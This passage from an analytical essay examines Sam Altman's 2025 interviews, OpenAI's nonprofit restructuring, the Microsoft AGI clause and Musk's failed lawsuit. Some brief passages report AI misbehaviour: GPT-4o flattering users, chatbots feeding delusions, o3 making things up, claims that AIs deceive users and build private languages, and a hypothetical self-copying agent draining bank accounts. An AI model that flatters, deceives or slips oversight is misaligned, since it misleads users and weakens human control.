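Roose asked what had changed since Altman urged Congress to regulate AI in 2023. Altman said he still wanted some regulation, but had become close to "jaded" about whether policymakers could keep up with the technology. He said a patchwork of state laws would be "a real mess", and that a detailed bill that took three years to write would be out of date. He preferred an adaptable framework for "the really risky capabilities".

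This is a better reason for dropping the licensing agency than the one he gave at TED, but it doesn't obviously count against an agency. Legislatures create agencies largely because agencies can change rules faster than legislatures can pass laws. An agency that could update its tests every few months would be close to the adaptable framework he described. He didn't say who would run that framework.

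He was less sure of himself on mental health. That spring OpenAI had adjusted its GPT-4o model after it became too eager to agree with users, and reports had since emerged of chatbots drawing people into conspiracy theories and mystical delusions. Altman said that OpenAI tried to cut off such conversations or steer people in crisis towards professional help, and that it didn't want to repeat earlier technology companies' mistake of reacting too slowly. One of the hosts suggested a plain warning that ChatGPT is not God. Altman said the model did tell people things like that, but "we haven't yet figured out how a warning gets through" to users on the edge of a psychotic break.

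Lightcap pointed to people ChatGPT had helped, such as a man he met while surfing in Costa Rica who wept as he described how it had saved his marriage. ChatGPT may have helped many more people than it has harmed, but that doesn't answer the hosts' question, because OpenAI could keep the benefits and still do more for the people harmed.

The hosts came closest to discussing loss of control when one of them complained that o3, OpenAI's reasoning model at the time, was a "crafty, shifty assistant" that made things up more than its predecessors. Altman agreed that it had got a little worse and said the next version would be much better because OpenAI had learned more about aligning reasoning models, or making them behave as intended. He also said he wanted many copies of o3 working for him in the background all the time, but wouldn't want them to start acting without his approval while he slept.

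### Theo Von and legal privilege

The comedian Theo Von interviewed Altman for an hour and a half at OpenAI's office in San Francisco, and the episode came out on July 23. When Von asked whether AI had to obey any laws, Altman said he most wanted a law that would protect what people tell a chatbot, as existing law protects what they tell a doctor or lawyer. He said people, especially young people, used ChatGPT as a therapist or life coach. Without that protection, OpenAI might have to hand over those conversations in a lawsuit, which he called "very screwed up", according to the transcript of This Past Weekend's *#599* (2025).

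Someone who confides in ChatGPT because therapy is too expensive deserves some of the legal protection that a richer person gets with a therapist. But therapists have duties as well as privilege. They need a licence, owe their patients confidentiality, and in many places must act when a patient threatens somebody. Altman mentioned no comparable duties for OpenAI. Privilege would also limit only what courts can demand, so OpenAI could still use the conversations itself. And OpenAI was then fighting to keep its users' logs from the Times, so a broad privilege could have protected the company as well as its users. These problems don't make the idea wrong, but a law that gave users control over the privilege would be much better than one that gave it to the company.

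Altman told Von what he had told Roose about regulation. He wanted one national approach, because state rules would be a "crazy patchwork", and said "there have to be some guardrails". Von had brought up a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which Congress had by then dropped from President Trump's budget bill. Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the ban would have removed state rules without replacing them with federal ones. That is a fair objection to the ban, but it doesn't apply to a national standard, which Altman could consistently support while opposing both the ban and the patchwork.

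### What Altman said he feared

When Von asked what he feared about AI, Altman recalled a question someone had emailed him that morning, which he didn't quite understand. He gave it to GPT-5, which OpenAI had yet to release, and it answered perfectly. He said he "felt useless relative to the AI" and then got busy with something else. He also feared for users' mental health, particularly that of people who talk to a chatbot all day or treat one as a girlfriend or boyfriend, and said, "I don't have an answer yet."

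Much later he added a third, saying that the more powerful AI becomes, the more governments will want to watch everyone in case somebody uses it to build a bomb or a bioweapon. He was willing to give up some privacy for safety, but said governments have historically gone way too far, and he was "very afraid of that".

Von had earlier raised a fear of his own after hearing Yoshua Bengio say that some AIs deceived their users and that some were developing private languages to talk to each other. He asked how OpenAI dealt with that. Altman talked about the scientists of the Manhattan Project watching the first atomic explosion and asking what they had done. "There's clearly real risks," he said, adding that nobody could predict the future. He then offered the transistor as a less dramatic comparison but said nothing about deception, and Von didn't ask again.

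Lichtenberg (2025) put Altman's fears in the headline of *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity as 'this weird emergent thing'*, along with the quote "No one knows what happens next." In the transcript, Altman says this when Von asks whether historians will still have jobs. The article also attributes to Altman the argument that if OpenAI doesn't move quickly, someone less careful will, but he did not make that argument to Von. Fortune disclosed that it had used generative AI for the first draft. Still, Lichtenberg did notice that neither man discussed the danger to human life. eWeek's *Sam Altman's Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild* said the interview might be the most human anyone had ever seen Altman.

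Mowshowitz made that omission his main complaint. He found Von curious and engaging, but thought Altman had steered that curiosity away from the biggest dangers by acting as if they didn't exist. He was astonished that someone building superintelligence would list feeling useless and users' mental health as his fears and leave out loss of control. The transcript confirms that Altman left it out, but Mowshowitz overlooked a third fear, surveillance, which Altman expressed at least as strongly as the other two.

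Altman had named loss of control as a danger at TED. On July 22, the day before Von's episode came out, he told a Federal Reserve conference that loss-of-control incidents were one of three broad categories of AI risk, according to Fortune (2025). He didn't mention this danger to Von's audience, which was much larger than the room of bankers, even though Von's question about deception directly invited him to discuss it. Perhaps he was giving a personal answer, since Von had asked what he feared, while the Federal Reserve talk called for a list. By November, Cowen was describing him as more worried about AI persuading people by accident than about an intentional takeover.

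### An AI in charge of OpenAI

Altman told Von it would probably not be long before an AI could do his job. It could talk to every employee and user, which he could not, and he thought it would make better decisions in many cases. He said this was great and that he would find something else to do. Von didn't ask how anyone would remove an AI chief executive, though OpenAI's board had tried and failed to remove Altman in 2023.

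Von also asked whether the AI companies were in a race. "It certainly feels that way," Altman said, three months after calling the "crazy race" a caricature at TED. He compared it to the old competition over computer processor speeds, which ended when people stopped caring about the numbers. He was later more candid about the race than he had been with Anderson, saying that well-meaning people in technology, including those at OpenAI, could be "blinded by competition" and do harm.

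Altman told Von he had no finish line in mind. When pressed for one, he said it would be a new era when OpenAI would rather give its research computers to an AI that does research than to its own staff. At TED he had described self-improving models as a possible route to loss of control. With Von he moved on to how people would find other problems to solve, though he added that AI might be better than humans at everything.

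Altman had thought more about who would get the money. He said that if most of the gains went to the owners of the computers, society would need a new economic model, and he preferred giving everyone a share of AI itself to sending out monthly cheques. As "a crazy idea", he imagined the world producing 20 quintillion tokens a year (tokens are the pieces of text that language models generate). The market would get 12 quintillion, and the other eight would be divided equally among eight billion people, who could use, sell or pool them. He said each person would get a trillion tokens, but the correct figure is a billion. A bigger difficulty is that the owners would have to give up 40 percent of their capacity, either voluntarily or under compulsion.

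### What the hosts asked

The host's independence made a clear difference on some subjects. The chapter list in OpenAI's *Sam Altman on AGI, GPT-5, and what's next* includes parenthood, AGI, product names, privacy, advertising, computing power and new devices, but not safety. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Just Revealed OpenAI's Roadmap*, treated the episode as product news, which is reasonable for a company's own show. Altman's brother had no more reason than Mayne to make him uncomfortable. Roose and Newton pressed Altman by quoting Amodei's forecast and Altman's own testimony, and they got his most specific answers on jobs and regulation.

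But the interviewers, though independent, didn't ask about loss of control. They read Altman the line about the takeoff from his essay, and he told them that years of "extreme progress" were "pretty much on lock", including models able to do meaningful AI research. They asked Lightcap what this meant for the business. The lawsuit and the early entrance had taken up part of their time, and they chose to spend some of the rest on Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the reported tensions with Microsoft. Von, who knew far less about AI and was so friendly that he called Altman a "charming kind of Terminator", did ask about machines that deceive people.

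## October 2025: BG2, the restructuring and the AGI clause

On October 28, 2025, OpenAI completed the restructuring that Anderson had raised at TED and announced a new agreement with Microsoft. Three days later, the investor Brad Gerstner released an episode of his podcast BG2 with Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as guests.

### How the nonprofit kept control

OpenAI's first plan, announced in December 2024, would have separated the charity from the business. A new public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit hired staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that former OpenAI employee Page Hedley helped organize, quotes the announcement in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The campaign had urged the attorneys general of Delaware and California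 to block the plan.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California had power over the deal because OpenAI is a Delaware nonprofit with charitable assets in California. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of the state's charities, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". She had begun her review in October 2024. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI changed course after "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and California's Rob Bonta. In May 2025 it announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the new corporation. It also made clear that the caps on investors' profits would be removed.

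The October deal gave the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, 26 percent of the corporation, a stake worth about $130 billion. Microsoft got about 27 percent, and employees and other investors hold the remaining 47 percent. The foundation also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price is over ten times higher after 15 years.

Earlier in 2025, press reports had put the nonprofit's likely stake at about $30 billion, so it ended up with a much better deal than the one first discussed. But under the old structure it was entitled to all profits above the caps. OpenAI hasn't published the details of those caps or how many shares the nonprofit could get from the warrant, so outsiders can't tell whether it gained or lost overall. The caps would have mattered only if OpenAI became enormously profitable, which Altman predicts it will.

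### What the attorneys general obtained

Neither attorney general objected to the final deal, but both attached conditions. The main ones appear in OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025):

- The foundation alone appoints the corporation's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
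- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, can attend the corporation's board meetings but can't be one of its directors.
- The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or a change to the corporation's mission.

These powers are real, but much depends on who uses them. When the deal closed, the foundation's board had eight members, including Altman, and seven of them also sat on the corporation's board. OpenAI said the overlap would avoid "fragmented governance" and promised that a second director would leave the corporate board within a year. Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because he saw no evidence that it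 had ever imposed its values on the business. The previous board tried to do so once by firing Altman, but he returned within days.

Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but without the foundation they can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If votes follow the published stakes, removing a director without the foundation would take about nine-tenths of the remaining shares, so it couldn't happen without Microsoft's support.

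The committee's clearest power is to stop a release, but that would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during testing. The committee also has a broader right to approve safety decisions. Not For Private Gain pointed out that the scope of that right depends partly on documents the public hasn't seen.

### A conversation among shareholders

Gerstner founded Altimeter Capital, which invested an undisclosed sum in OpenAI in 2024, when investors valued the company at $157 billion. By October 2025 the valuation was $500 billion, according to *Sam Altman sometimes wishes OpenAI were public* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). So the host's firm and the other guest's company both stood to gain from OpenAI's success.

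In BG2's *All things AI w @altcap @sama & @satyanadella*, Gerstner began with Microsoft's stake, but Nadella said the bigger news was that the deal had created one of the world's largest nonprofits. Altman said he liked the structure because it "lets the nonprofit grow in value" while the corporation raises the capital it needs. He doubted that the nonprofit could have become so valuable any other way.

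OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, had announced that the foundation would start with a $25 billion commitment to health and "AI resilience" (Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*). Altman told Gerstner that most of the benefit to the world would come from companies selling good tools, but that market forces didn't always serve people's interests. He wanted to help cure diseases and make the resulting data widely available. He said resilience might mean cyber defence, AI safety research or economic studies, because "some things may get a little strange" during the transition.

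Altman's argument is sound as far as money goes, since a quarter of a very rich company can do more for medicine than full ownership of a lab that can't afford computers. But it doesn't address who would control OpenAI, which the attorneys general had spent a year on. Gerstner mentioned that California had not objected, but he didn't ask about the state's conditions or when the foundation would spend the $25 billion, for which OpenAI had given no timetable. He was more worried that the foundation might develop political biases. Its wealth is mostly OpenAI stock, so its budget for safety research depends on the share price of the company whose products most need that research.

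### What AGI was worth to Microsoft

In March Altman had called AGI an almost completely devalued term, but it still had commercial consequences in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traced the idea behind the clause to 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. If OpenAI built AGI, Microsoft's commercial rights would not extend to it, and the nonprofit could decide what to do with it, including not selling it.

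The AGI clause required a definition of AGI that both OpenAI and Microsoft could apply. OpenAI's historical definition, based on "most economically valuable work", was open to dispute. The Information reported in December 2024 that a 2023 agreement instead defined AGI as the point at which OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Under that standard, a system's capabilities would count only if they could generate enough profit.

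According to OpenAI's (2025) summary, the October 2025 agreement added a requirement that an independent panel of experts verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The companies rewrote the terms again six months later.

| Term | October 2025: if the panel verified AGI | Since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | The revenue-sharing agreement ended | Continue through 2030 whatever the technology does, up to a total cap |
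| Exclusive sale of OpenAI's developer interface on Azure, Microsoft's cloud | Ended; Altman said it would otherwise last through 2030 | No longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Continued through 2032, including models built after AGI | Continues through 2032, but is no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Ended, or expired in 2030 if that came first | Not mentioned in the announcement |

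Gerstner supposed, for the sake of argument, that Microsoft's revenue share was 15 percent. On revenue of $20 billion, OpenAI would then owe Microsoft $3 billion a year, and verified AGI would end the arrangement. The two companies therefore had opposing interests in when AGI was verified, since earlier verification would end OpenAI's payments sooner.

Gerstner reminded Nadella that he had told investors the day before that nobody was even close to AGI. Gerstner said Altman had sounded more optimistic, and asked whether they would need to call in the panel within two or three years. Altman said it was good to have a process, and that he expected "several surprising twists and turns" but the two companies would continue to be good partners. Nadella agreed. Altman added that even if OpenAI had superintelligence tomorrow, it would still want Microsoft's help in getting it to people.

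Nadella's view suited Microsoft, but it was also reasonable, since the models of 2025 still failed the knowledge-work test from TED. Altman's answer is harder to assess because it contains no forecast. He may have been tactful, since predicting that AGI was near would have sounded like opening a negotiation with Nadella, who was beside him. But he also didn't define AGI, even though this was the one setting where his definition had direct financial consequences.

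The panel was a sensible addition, because OpenAI should not be the only judge of a claim that would save it billions. But experts can only interpret a vague definition, not make it precise, and neither company published the definition the panel would apply.

In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the definition of AGI and the process for declaring it were unchanged. On April 27, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and The Verge concluded that the AGI clause was dead. As of December 2026, declaring AGI would no longer end OpenAI's payments or Microsoft's licence to its models. It might still affect Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods, since the April announcement didn't mention them.

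The clause had lost its original purpose even earlier, when the October agreement gave Microsoft rights to models built after AGI. Not For Private Gain called the end of the nonprofit's special authority over AGI "a poignant loss". I think that was the right reaction, because although the Safety and Security Committee can still stop a dangerous release, the nonprofit no longer has a reserved right to keep a safe and very profitable AGI out of commercial hands.

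### "I'll find you a buyer"

Gerstner then asked how a company with a reported $13 billion in revenue could commit to spending $1.4 trillion on computing, which he called the biggest question he had heard all week.

Altman replied, "We're doing well more revenue than that," and told Gerstner, "If you want to sell your shares, I'll find you a buyer." He said "enough", and claimed that the people expressing "breathless concern" about OpenAI's spending would be thrilled to buy its stock. He said he sometimes wished OpenAI were a public company, so that those predicting its collapse could bet against the shares and "get burned on that".

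Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that Altman "quickly became defensive", which is fair. Gerstner had asked how OpenAI would pay, and eager buyers for OpenAI shares show only that investors expect the company to succeed. The question was hardly hostile, since Gerstner told Nadella after Altman left that his firm was "a buyer, not a seller".

Altman went on to say he was making a "forward bet" that revenue would keep growing steeply from ChatGPT, cloud computing sales, consumer devices and AI that automates science. "We might screw it up," he said, but added that without the computers OpenAI could not build the models or earn the revenue. Nadella said OpenAI had beaten every business plan he had seen from it. He was well placed to know, but Microsoft also had a financial interest in OpenAI's success, since OpenAI had just agreed to buy another $250 billion of its services.

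When Gerstner suggested that revenue might pass $100 billion in 2028 or 2029, Altman asked, "How about 27?" Gerstner had spread the spending over four or five years, which comes to at least $280 billion a year. A week later Altman wrote on X that the period was about eight years, or $175 billion a year on average. Revenue of $100 billion would cover little more than half of that, even if none of it went to salaries. OpenAI would need years of further growth, a lot of outside capital, or both. Gerstner estimated that a stock market listing might raise $100 billion to $200 billion, but Altman said the company had no date in mind.

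Altman said there would be a glut of computing power "for sure", though he couldn't say whether it would come in two years or six. He said the cost of a given level of AI had been falling about fortyfold a year, and that if a very cheap source of energy arrived, many people would be "extremely burned" by contracts they had already signed. OpenAI had signed more of those contracts than almost anyone. But he argued that if the price of computing fell a hundredfold, people would use much more than a hundred times as much. That demand could keep the machines in use, but it wouldn't necessarily help a company that had agreed to pay the old price for them.

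### State laws and a missing subject

Gerstner complained that "doomerism" had gained ground in Washington and that Congress had failed to override state AI laws. He singled out Colorado's AI Act, which he said created a new class of litigants. Altman said of the law, "I literally don't know what we're supposed to do", and repeated his objection to a patchwork of state rules. Nadella said that OpenAI and Microsoft could cope but start-ups would struggle. He wanted federal safety rules.

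Nadella's point about start-ups is the best argument for a single national law. But Gerstner misdescribed the Colorado act. As passed in 2024, it let only the state's attorney general enforce it and gave individuals no new right to sue. Nobody mentioned that two states had just obtained the most specific legal commitments on safety that OpenAI had ever made. Those commitments show that state officials could get something useful from OpenAI while Congress was getting nothing. They don't prove that 50 AI statutes would work, because attorneys general supervise charities under much older laws.

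Altman stayed for about half an hour, and no one asked him about loss of control or any other catastrophic risk. He mentioned safety research only as something the foundation might fund. When Gerstner asked what would surprise people in 2026, Altman hoped for "very small scientific discoveries". OpenAI's unit distance result easily surpassed that in May 2026.

Other interviewers that month did raise safety. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), Tyler Cowen asked about releasing untraceable agents, and Altman said one that could copy itself across the internet and empty bank accounts might need oversight. In a16z's *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*, he expected "some really bad stuff to happen" but wanted careful safety testing only for "extremely superhuman" models. In March he had defended testing frontier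 models, a much lower threshold.

### The former employees and Elon Musk

In April 2025, twelve former employees filed a brief supporting Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. They argued that the nonprofit's control was essential to the mission and that OpenAI had used it to recruit people. OpenAI replied that the nonprofit would remain. Under the plan at the time, it would have remained but lost control of the company, which was what the former employees objected to. OpenAI's reversal of the plan in May addressed much of their objection.

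Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years and left its board in 2018 after the other founders refused to give him control. In August 2024 he sued in federal court, accusing Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves. He wanted up to $150 billion returned to the nonprofit, both men removed and the for-profit company dismantled, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

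OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk had supported creating a for-profit arm, that he had donated without conditions, and that he was trying to hurt a competitor of his own company, xAI. Altman had made a similar point online the weekend after the BG2 episode. When Musk accused him of stealing a nonprofit, Altman replied that he had helped turn "the thing you left for dead" into what should become the largest nonprofit ever.

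The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. Musk's lawyers spent hours on Altman's firing in 2023 to cast doubt on his honesty. They also confronted Brockman with an old journal entry saying it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out. But on May 18, 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. They did not go past the first question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

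Musk had three years to sue after learning of the conduct he complained about. He said the breach was not complete, or at least not apparent to him, until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the profit caps. OpenAI pointed to the creation of the for-profit company in 2019. The jury found that he had known before August 5, 2021, which was exactly three years before he filed (Swift and Miller (2026), in *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial*). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, including one against Microsoft for aiding the breach.

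Both sides overstated what the decision meant. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called it "substantive" and said the facts showed that OpenAI was a mission-driven nonprofit, but the jury ruled only on when Musk knew enough to sue. Musk wrote that there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by stealing a charity, but no jury has found that either. The Decoder (2026) reported that Musk had announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit. According to Fortune (2026), the judge suggested that the appeal might be hard to win. Even a successful appeal would probably lead to another trial, since the court never decided whether OpenAI had broken its promises.
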